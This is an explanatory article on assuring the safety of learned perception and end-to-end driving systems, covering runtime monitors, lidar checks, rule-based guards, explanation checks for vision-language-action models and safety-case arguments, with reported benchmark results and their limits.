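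The gated design applies the written rules first. Anything 8 feet or taller is a "no", and anything shorter that satisfies $Ped1$ is a "yes". Only the remaining objects go to the network, and developers could train it on those alone. The combined output always satisfies the rules, so a monitor that checked the same rules would find no violations. But the network cannot correct the rules' mistakes. Even if it has learned to recognise a child on her father's shoulders, the gate outputs "no" when the pair are 8 feet or taller.

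The designs differ most when the network is wrong about someone the rules don't mention. Suppose it answers "no" for a person in a wheelchair:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety envelope | The obstacle detector reports something solid, and the car avoids it |
| Simplex, low confidence | The height rule classifies the object as a pedestrian |
| Simplex, high confidence | The wrong answer stands |
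| Runtime monitor | "No" breaks neither rule, so there is no alarm |
| Gated design | Neither rule decides, so the wrong answer stands |

The envelope works best because it doesn't depend on the category "pedestrian". The monitor and the gate also have the grounding problem, because they have to check $Ped1$.

### A lidar check with a speed limit

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a system close to a safety envelope. Despite its name, the system doesn't use a confidence score. They noted that in three of four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, the driving system had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. Avoiding these objects didn't require knowing what they were.

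The team's lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, which hit the road at increasing distances. The software measures the slope from each point to the next, which is nearly zero on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a car. It treats a jump in slope of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle. None of this comes from training, so the team could calculate how tall an object must be for the lidar to detect it at a given distance.

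For each obstacle, the software checks whether the learned detector has also reported it. If the detector has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the software brakes. If the detector has reported the obstacle, the software doesn't intervene, even when a collision is coming, because it can't determine whether hitting a deer is better than swerving into traffic. Salay and Czarnecki's envelope is broader, because it would also cover a planner that drives into something the detector has reported.

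The design comes with a guarantee. The car will not hit a stationary obstacle of a specified minimum height that the learned detector has missed, as long as its speed stays below

$$v_{safe} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's braking, $L$ the computing delay and $D$ the distance available for stopping. For the simulated car, with braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 75 centimetres tall, the limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Working backwards, $D$ is only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100. If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 47 km/h. A person lying in the road is lower than 75 centimetres, so covering that case would require a lower limit or a better lidar.

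Weather matters even more. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 10 metres, the simulated car could drive at about 44 km/h. With a range of one metre, the method fails because it needs a laser point on the ground in front of the obstacle, and the nearest point the laser hits on the ground is 3.9 metres away.

The team ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path, and in a third of them they deleted that vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the results of those runs matched those of a car that braked fully from the start. The team also applied the lidar check to 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's cars, where it passed an automatic test for 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate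 labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the software had split in two, so it counted no misses.

That is a good result, but it depends on the team's own inspection, and the count excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres. The proof covers only the step that separates the ground from obstacles. It doesn't cover the later filtering, which removes false detections but could also remove a real one. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, although braking would still make the collision less severe.

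### Correcting commands and planned paths

Some newer cars use end-to-end driving, in which one trained model maps sensor data to a path or to commands. These cars may have no separate pedestrian detector to build rules around, but engineers can still apply rules to the model's output. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) placed a programmed guard between one such model, TFv6, and the car's controls.

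The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance in the style of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Each rule produces a limit on one control. For a red light at distance $d$, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can stop and compares it with the actual speed $v$:

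$$v_{stop} = \sqrt{2ad}, \qquad u \le \frac{v_{stop} - v}{v_{comfort}}$$

Here $u$ runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and $v_{comfort}$ sets how strongly the guard reacts. Suppose the stop line is 15 metres away, the assumed braking is 4 m/s² and $v_{comfort}$ is 5 m/s. The car can stop in time from about 11 m/s, but it is travelling at 13.5 m/s, so $u$ may be at most about −0.5. If the model outputs a throttle of 0.3, the guard replaces it with half braking and leaves the steering unchanged. Engineers can trace each correction to a rule, and they don't have to retrain the model.

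The team tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare hazards with 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair has familiar objects and layouts, and the other has unfamiliar ones. The team ran each route three times.

| | TFv6 alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
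| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The paper's headline figures are 15 per cent higher success, a relative rise from 70.7 to 81.3, and up to 53 per cent fewer safety-critical collisions, which is the drop in pedestrian collisions. If the collision figures cover 300 drives on unfamiliar routes, as their rounding suggests, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about once in 20 comparisons, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The fall in collisions with fixed objects, from about 45 to 23, is harder to explain by chance. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, so differences between the two set-ups may also have contributed to the improvements.

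However, the guard also slowed the vehicle and caused more routes to run out of time. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with situations familiar to the model, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. A guard that intervenes only when necessary shouldn't lower the success rate, so some of its braking was probably needless.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) corrects the planned path instead of the command. It starts with DiffusionDrive, a model that plans the next four seconds, and creates alternatives to the model's first choice by changing the heading or speed by 5 per cent or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, scores all the paths for safety and picks the safest. Training also penalises leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly.

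On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans for recorded traffic scenes, the number of plans with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. A plan gets zero if it causes a collision, leaves the permitted road area or goes in the wrong direction. Sural and Rajkumar don't report the effects of the training penalties and the run-time selection separately, so the selection may account for only part of the drop. Neither system drove a real car in these tests.

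### Errors that the monitor shares

The DriveSafer results point to a weakness of many runtime checks. Plans that left the road fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for most of the improvement, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. One likely reason is that the road check uses a map, while the collision check uses the model's own predictions of where other road users will be. If the model doesn't detect a cyclist, a path through the cyclist passes the check. The map is a separate source of information, but it helps only if the car can locate itself to within a fraction of a lane. Small changes to a path may also be less effective at preventing collisions than at preventing the car from clipping a kerb.

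The neuro-symbolic guard has the same weakness in its pedestrian rule, which relies on the model to detect the pedestrian. The guard's obstacle rule is stronger because it also uses radar to find solid objects of any kind. In one simulated scene, the model accelerated towards a painted wall that it had misidentified as open road, and the guard stopped the car.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for errors that an object detector does not flag itself. Their framework, FAME, turns a rule in temporal logic into a small monitoring program. The rule they tested requires any pedestrian within 30 metres to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran the monitor with the detector YOLOv4 in the CARLA simulator, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in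 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of them.

In one of these runs, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor caught the error because the detector had reported the pedestrian earlier. If the pedestrian had first appeared during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier report to compare with. In the two runs where the monitor failed, the detector labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

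Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the correct label is available, but a car on the road has no such label to check against. The 29 out of 31 measures only how well the monitor detects violations of its own rule, and the experiment did not measure how many crashes the alarms would prevent. In another run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dipped for three frames. The monitor raised an alarm, although the detector had detected the pedestrian throughout.

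As one remedy, Salay and Czarnecki suggest training different kinds of detector on the same data and combining their outputs by voting. This can remove errors peculiar to one detector, but if the data contains no wheelchair users, all the detectors may miss them. They also mention using different training data, which reduces this risk but requires collecting and labelling more images.

A stronger remedy is a check with its own sensor and a simpler method, such as the lidar check of Bansal and colleagues. But even separate sensors can fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a calibration error, which shifts the measured positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. A software fault can also freeze or delay the data before the car combines it. Engineers therefore have to monitor calibration and timing too, which adds components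 that can fail.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that functional-safety standards require engineers to analyse failures with a common cause and failures that spread between the monitor and the learned component, and to remove their root causes. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet the integrity level originally assigned to that component. Yang and Wang suggest that a level B monitor could support a learned component in a level D function. ISO 26262 does allow engineers to divide a level D requirement between two independent level B components, but the learned component would then have to reach level B itself, which is difficult without a complete specification.

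### Confident mistakes

Simplex depends on the network having low confidence when it is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, so engineers can't use the raw scores to detect failures. For example, FAME's detector labelled the pedestrian a statue with high confidence, so a Simplex system with the same detector would have accepted the label and never applied the height rule.

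Salay and Czarnecki suggest Bayesian methods, which can estimate confidence more reliably. These help on average, but even a perfectly calibrated detector is wrong one time in 100 when its confidence is 0.99. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the car then uses the conservative rule more often and slows for more bins.

A monitor can also ignore the confidence score and check whether the image resembles the training data, as in the simulated emergency brake SMIRK. The 2022 paper *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* offers a way to judge whether this is worthwhile by measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost when the monitor rejects good answers.

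*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied such measures to a system that helps aircraft land by camera. Without a monitor, the remaining hazard was 0.202. Checks on the operating conditions and on unfamiliar images reduced it to 0.127, with a loss of availability of 0.275. The check for unfamiliar images effectively rejected degraded ones, but it also rejected many that the network handled correctly, for example in fog. A car that rejects its camera image in traffic must respond immediately, whereas an aircraft can often abandon a landing and try again.

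### Braking for nothing

If the car brakes hard at every alarm, each false alarm causes the ghost braking that SMIRK's designers rated as a hazard. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in their 100 ordinary runs, but they point out that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, or one false alarm in 28 runs. That would be far too many for a car that brakes hard each time.

Waiting for several frames before reacting removes brief false alarms, but at 72 km/h the car travels 6 metres during a 0.3-second delay and 20 metres during a one-second delay. Uber's test car in Tempe had a one-second delay to avoid false alarms. A graded response is usually better. The neuro-symbolic guard first prevents the car from accelerating towards an obstacle and brakes only when the gap becomes unsafe. It also ignores objects that are not on the planned path, such as parked cars beside the road, but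 this makes it dependent on the model's plan.

Engineers also have to keep the thresholds up to date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a monitor can fail by becoming outdated as sensors degrade or the surroundings change. A monitor tuned on clean cameras may raise more false alarms after a winter of road salt, and loosening its thresholds to stop them can make it miss real failures.

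### Where to stop

A correct alarm doesn't determine what the car should do next. Stopping is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing or in a motorway lane. In one simulated scene, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard found no safe way to continue and stopped the car. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the stopped car could be in the way of oncoming traffic. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as the Cruise collision showed.

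Yang and Wang describe two alternatives to an immediate stop. The car can continue with reduced performance, for example by slowing down, leaving more distance and alerting a driver, or it can switch to a backup system. Slowing down is easy, but it doesn't help if the car can no longer detect where the road is, and a driverless car has no driver to alert. A backup system keeps the car moving, but it has to be good enough to drive the car.

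*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) combines several of these measures. Multiple learned detectors run in parallel, and a voter excludes any that disagree too much with the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a programmed lidar system that groups nearby points and fits simple shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An emergency stop is still available, and a remote operator can take over when the car can't resolve the problem. The team reports testing both monitors on real vehicles, whereas FAME and the neuro-symbolic guard were tested in simulation.

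The lidar backup avoids the learned detectors' training errors, but a cylinder also fits a litter bin, so the car will have to drive cautiously. It also needs a rule for which system to rely on when they disagree. Aslam and colleagues compare this to a Byzantine failure, in which a faulty component can give any answer, including a plausible one. If the lidar reports an obstacle and the learned detectors report an empty road, the right response depends on how likely the obstacle is to be real and how dangerous it would be to stop for nothing. A partial specification of a pedestrian doesn't determine that response.

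## Does the approach still work when one network does all the driving?

Most of the rules so far apply to outputs that engineers can read before the car acts on them, such as a "yes" from a pedestrian detector or a list of objects and their positions. Salay and Czarnecki assumed such outputs exist. In their proposals, a learned component is one part of an architecture designed by engineers, and they excluded end-to-end driving. Tesla and Wayve now build their cars around a single trained model, and Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye use end-to-end learning alongside other safeguards.

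### Finding a place for one requirement

Take SMIRK's requirement to place a pedestrian within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres of the true position. In a car with separate stages, the path is

$$path = Plan(Predict(Perceive(I)))$$

and the requirement constrains $Perceive(I)$. Testers can compare that output with the pedestrian's true position. After a crash, engineers can look up whether perception missed the person or planning mishandled a correct report.

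A pure end-to-end network computes $path = F(I)$ and never outputs a list of pedestrians. The closest requirement engineers can write is about the path, for example that it must stay at least a metre from every pedestrian. The advantage is that this directly constrains where the car goes, which is what can injure people. But "pedestrian" now refers to a person in the street rather than an output of the software, so checking the requirement means locating pedestrians some other way. Their exact positions are available in a simulator, but a car on the road needs a second detector to find them.

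A good path is also weak evidence that the network detected the person. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is waiting at the kerb, two metres from the car's path. A network that has detected her and one that hasn't may both plan to drive straight on and satisfy the rule. The difference shows only if she moves. In a car with separate stages, a failure to detect her would be visible in the list every time the car passed her.

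Engineers also can no longer divide up the requirements. In a car with separate stages, a part that can't cause dangerous braking may get a lower integrity level, but any weight in a single network might affect the brakes, so the whole network must meet the highest level. Engineers can trace a hazard only to the network as a whole. Retraining the network to recognise wheelchair users can also change how it behaves at red lights.

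| Architecture | Where the requirement can go | What a check on the road needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | List of objects | Another sensor, or rules about consistency |
| One model with readable intermediate outputs | List of objects and path | The same, plus evidence that the path depends on the list |
| Sensor data to path only | Path | A separate way to find pedestrians |
| Model that also outputs an explanation | Explanation and path | A way to compare the text with the scene and the path |

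### What the models output

The term "end-to-end" covers three of those four rows. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system that developers train as a whole for the final driving task, whether or not it has recognisable parts. PilotNet, from 2016, turned the image from a front camera into a steering command and learned from human driving. UniAD, from 2023, still detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts movements, but its developers trained these tasks together to serve planning.

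Whether the intermediate outputs still exist in the finished car matters for safety checks. Developers may train a network to detect pedestrians only because this improves its internal representation, then remove that output before deployment. Guan and colleagues distinguish such outputs from those that stay visible while the car drives, which a monitor can use. Even when these outputs stay visible, the planned path may not depend on them. A car that has been slowing down for two seconds will probably keep slowing down, so a model can plan a plausible path from the car's own motion while making little use of the camera. The survey cites research that found shortcuts of this kind.

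Vision-language-action models also generate text. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, receives camera video and the car's recent motion. It first generates a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red". A second part then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds from the language model's internal state. AutoVLA, a research model, outputs text and then builds its path from a fixed vocabulary of small movements. In both models, the camera images also influence the path directly, so the text can be wrong or irrelevant without the path changing.

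### The case for a single learned driver

Wayve's position paper, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), argues that hand-designed interfaces between stages are a weakness because they discard information and force the world into categories. Its example is a system that misinterprets a pedestrian walking a bicycle because none of its categories fits well. Something similar happened in Tempe, where Uber's software lost track of a woman's movement whenever it changed her label. A network without labels can't make that mistake, but it can still fail to respond to her.

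They then argue that learned driving can be made safe. Assurance would rest on the whole architecture around the network and on the usual verification and validation. Simpler, interpretable methods would guard against specific failures, and a large body of driving evidence would support the rest. The argument about simpler methods is well supported, since the guard on the end-to-end model TFv6, for example, enforced rules about red lights and obstacles without a readable account of the model's decisions.

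The argument from evidence is harder to assess. Hawke and colleagues compare it with medicine, where regulators can approve a drug on trial results without a full explanation of how it works. But developers keep changing a network by retraining it, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Hawke and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open how developers could quickly revalidate a retrained network. Wayve's London taxis still carry safety drivers.

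Tesla's argument is mainly about capability. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying the company used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he thinks the network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. This is a fair objection to rulebooks, whose priorities can be arbitrary. But the argument doesn't explain how anyone would establish that the network has learned the right values, and Elluswamy's remark about debugging implies that faults are now harder to find.

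Tesla has nevertheless gone further than Wayve in removing the human. According to the speaker's biography for the 2026 conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said early that year that the company's robotaxis in Austin were operating without a safety driver, using cameras but no radar, lidar or detailed maps. A car with only cameras has no separate physical measurement of distance to check the network against, so the lidar check that Bansal and colleagues built would be impossible on it.

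### Keeping some structure

Waymo trains its driving model end to end but keeps readable outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines camera, lidar and radar data and passes rich internal representations from part to part, so that training can use errors in the final path to correct every stage. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, so the pedestrian requirement can still be applied to those outputs. A separate onboard layer then checks each path the model proposes.

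Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said the company needs it because pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, so his account deserves weight, but neither source gives test results for the systems Waymo rejected. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start.

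The layer may not be fully independent of the driving model. Waymo describes it as AI-based, so it isn't simply a set of programmed rules, and the 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the driving model's outputs. If the layer relies on those signals to locate pedestrians, it may also miss people the model has missed. A separate layer can still catch a path that violates a speed limit or runs into an object the model has reported.

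NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving model with a parallel "classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Engineers can put the pedestrian requirement into the classical system, whose stages they can inspect. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's full system also includes a policy and safety evaluator. This is a sensible way to combine a capable model with a checkable one, but the car is not driverless. NVIDIA describes the version planned for the United States as Level 2++, an industry term for advanced assistance that a human driver has to supervise.

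Mobileye keeps more of the traditional division between sensing, planning and acting. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a separate model for each, combined with some end-to-end learning. The company also retains its safe-distance formula, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so its design has to produce, in readable form, the distances and speeds that the formula needs.

For decisions with more than two possible answers, Mobileye proposes three systems. A primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane runs, and a guardian judges whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the prediction of a fallback system. Suppose each of the three fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The result is wrong in these cases:

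- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability $\varepsilon^2$.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, with probability of about $\varepsilon^2$.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, again with probability of about $\varepsilon^2$.

The total is about $3\varepsilon^2$. If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million. But suppose one failure in a hundred affects all three systems at once, perhaps because low sun blinds cameras they share. This adds ten failures per million decisions, so the combination fails more than four times as often as the formula predicts. The benefit depends largely on how independent the systems are, which is hard to measure when joint failures are rare.

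Mobileye also argues that average performance is not enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) discusses the mean time between failures, the usual benchmark for comparison with human drivers. According to AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye's method requires a car to match human drivers statistically and to avoid unreasonable risks, and the provider must disclose which risks it considers unreasonable. Avoiding those risks still requires written rules, even if a network does most of the driving.

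General Motors has adopted the name "compound AI" for a similar mixture. GM's *Compound AI* claims that the industry is converging on designs that keep end-to-end learning but restore structure where it matters most. The designs of Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye fit this description, but Tesla's and Wayve's main driving models fit it less well.

### A safety case without components

Engineers who can't divide a safety argument by component can divide it by situation instead. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and can take instructions in ordinary language. These instructions create a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is behind it.

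The team started with the usual hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the system, such as processing the camera image properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each combination, they considered what would happen if the function failed. They also analysed "safe events", the expected results of following a harmless instruction. This is useful because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the rule against following dangerous ones.

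From this they derived two reusable argument patterns, RI and AAI. RI is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and AAI is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, and each part needs its own evidence. So an engineer can place the requirement "do not obey an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian" under reversing.

But the system has to detect the pedestrian to meet it. The safety case covers detection under the general goal of processing camera information properly, while the team developed the goals about instructions in detail. The patterns help engineers notice missing evidence, but the paper doesn't measure how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. The argument also applies only to the simulator, and the team plans to cover ambiguous instructions and conflicts between inputs later.

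The wider problem with published end-to-end systems is the limited evidence that they are safe. Guan and colleagues conclude that this evidence is "still dominated by benchmark performance" and that formal verification is much less developed. Many benchmarks compare a planned path with the one a human took in a recording. The recording doesn't change when the model makes a mistake, so the test can't show whether the car would recover. The score can also penalise a safe path because the human chose another. Simulators that respond to the car avoid both problems but may differ from real streets. Guan and colleagues surveyed public research, and they note that companies may do safety work that they don't publish.

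### Checking the explanation

A vision-language-action model seems to offer a replacement for the lost intermediate outputs. If it outputs "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", engineers can treat the sentence as a specification for that moment and check whether the planned path stops. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on 150 pairs of explanations and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes. NVIDIA had reconstructed the scenes from real drives.

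A wrong explanation makes a bad specification, so the team first judged the explanations without looking at the paths. They counted an explanation as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reason justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 explanations, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim the scene didn't support, for example that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. The team found 61 of the 75 explanations for keeping in lane reliable, but only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. They had chosen the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

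Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless.

Detecting a mismatch automatically is difficult, partly because roads bend. In one scene, the model's explanation was to nudge left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The team therefore gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane and asked it to judge whether the path matched the explanation. With the best of the four judging models, this monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matches. Without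 the lane information, the same judging model found 18 and wrongly flagged 15.

As a safety monitor, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second, so a car that braked at every alarm would brake constantly. People had also removed 50 unreliable explanations from the test by hand, along with the eight unsafe paths that came with them. A car would need an automatic check that each explanation fits the scene, and that check would have to recognise what is in the scene.

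### Whether the words affect the driving

Even when a model's explanation agrees with its path, the explanation may not be the reason for the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the text inside four models and generating the path again. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they subtracted the change in the path that a paraphrase caused. They also measured the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

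Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision into a different one moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the decision did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. On the same recordings, rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path by only 0.26 metres, while deleting the text moved it by 0.67 metres. AutoVLA's path thus depended more on whether there was any text than on its content. In ORION, another model, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

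Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. For Alpamayo 1.5, that judgement depends on the comparison, because blanking every camera is an extreme change. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres on average, which can matter a great deal in traffic.

Manalu and colleagues then compared the direction each model stated with the direction its path took. AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 187 of 202 cases in one data set, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. This seems to reverse the earlier result, because AutoVLA's text agreed with its path but barely influenced it. This may be because AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo's low figure may be partly an artefact, because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended. As the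 trash-bin example shows, a bend in the road can make a correct nudge left look like a move to the right.

Other studies disagree about how much the text matters. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The driving models produced nearly identical paths whenever they had camera images or the car's recent motion, and the paper calls the reasoning "ornamental". However, Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions and ORION's does not. Manalu and colleagues' results for both models are consistent with that finding. The text's influence probably differs between models, so a developer has to test it for each one, and again after retraining.

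For a monitor, whether the text and the path agree matters more than whether one influenced the other. If the text is "stop" and the path continues, something is wrong, whichever caused the other. Engineers investigating a crash need to know whether one influenced the other, because otherwise "slowed for the pedestrian" is no evidence that the car slowed because of the pedestrian.

Developers can also train a network to plan paths that match its stated decisions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several models trained with rewards for this, but notes that guaranteed constraints still come mainly from rule-based software outside these models. Even guaranteed agreement would only ensure that the path matches the statement. If the network fails to detect a woman stepping off the kerb, it could state "keep lane since the road ahead is clear" and plan a matching path that hits her.

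## How does a safety case cover what no specification describes?

A pedestrian detection network can miss a woman at the kerb and still satisfy every rule its developers have written down. The safety case therefore needs other evidence that such misses are rare. Engineers can combine the partial specification with statistical tests, monitoring after release and requirements on the data set.

Suppose they want to show that a car on certain city streets dangerously misses at most one pedestrian in a million encounters. An encounter is one meeting with a pedestrian for whom the car has to brake, and a miss is dangerous if it lasts until the car can no longer stop in time. (This target and the calculations based on it are illustrations, not figures from a real safety case.)

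### How a missing photograph becomes a collision

Salay and Czarnecki treat the partial specification and the data requirements as two parts of one safety requirement, which must jointly address the ways the component could cause harm. Because the specification is incomplete, reviewers must also check that the two parts adequately cover the range of inputs. For example, the rule about standing figures with heads and limbs covers most adults on foot but not people in wheelchairs, so the data requirements have to cover them.

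Burton describes how a gap in the data can lead to harm. If the training data contains too few wheelchair users, the network may be weak at recognising seated people. This weakness has no effect until a triggering condition, such as a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, causes the network to make an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later checks, such as a comparison with lidar, don't correct it.

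Engineers can collect evidence about each link in this chain. They can measure the system's failure rate directly, test for particular weaknesses, and measure how many errors the runtime checks catch. If the results fall short, they can improve the data or the design and measure again. With shortened notation, Burton's argument is

$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\big(E_k \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k \ge DC_k\big)\;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

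Here $E_k$ is the test result for property $k$, such as accuracy on wheelchair users, and $VT_k$ is its target. $OT_k$ is the share of errors of kind $k$ that the runtime checks catch, and $DC_k$ is the share they need to catch. The conclusion is that the failure rate $\lambda$ is low enough to meet the acceptance criterion $AC$. The arrow is labeled *ind* because the step is inductive, so the measurements make the conclusion likely but don't prove it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants engineers to make it as small as possible.

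| Part of the argument | What it adds for a wheelchair user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Partial specification | The answer must stay the same in light snow | "No" in both cases satisfies the rule |
| Data set requirements | The data must include wheelchair users | The images may all show similar places |
| Statistical tests | An estimate of how often the car misses her | The tests may include too few people like her |
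| Field monitoring | A chance to find misses after release | A confident miss may leave no record |

Engineers can write such weaknesses into the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call them defeaters in their Assurance 2.0 method, under which developers must either answer each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues apply the method to end-to-end driving in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). They look for missing claims at each stage of development using a checklist from manufacturing that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This is a sensible way to search for gaps, but a checklist can't show that the list of defeaters is complete.

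### What the data set has to contain

Developers commonly gather training data from as many sources as possible, often reusing data collected for other purposes. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that this doesn't guarantee good coverage of the situations in which the system will operate. If the car often meets poorly covered situations, its error there can be arbitrarily large.

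Salay and Czarnecki borrow a remedy from software testing, in which engineers divide the possible inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour, then sample the combinations. For the pedestrian detector, they might distinguish three ways of moving (on foot, in a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle), three levels of light, three distances and three degrees of concealment, which gives 81 combinations. High-risk combinations need more images, so that the network makes fewer errors where an error does the most harm. A wheelchair user close to the car at night would need more images than an adult far away in daylight.

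Software can use the partial specification to generate some of the data. Figures that satisfy the sufficient condition can serve as positive examples, and objects that violate the necessary condition, such as a ten-foot post, can serve as negative ones. Software can also add snow to existing photographs and keep their labels. But no written rule describes a person in a wheelchair, so somebody still has to collect the original photographs.

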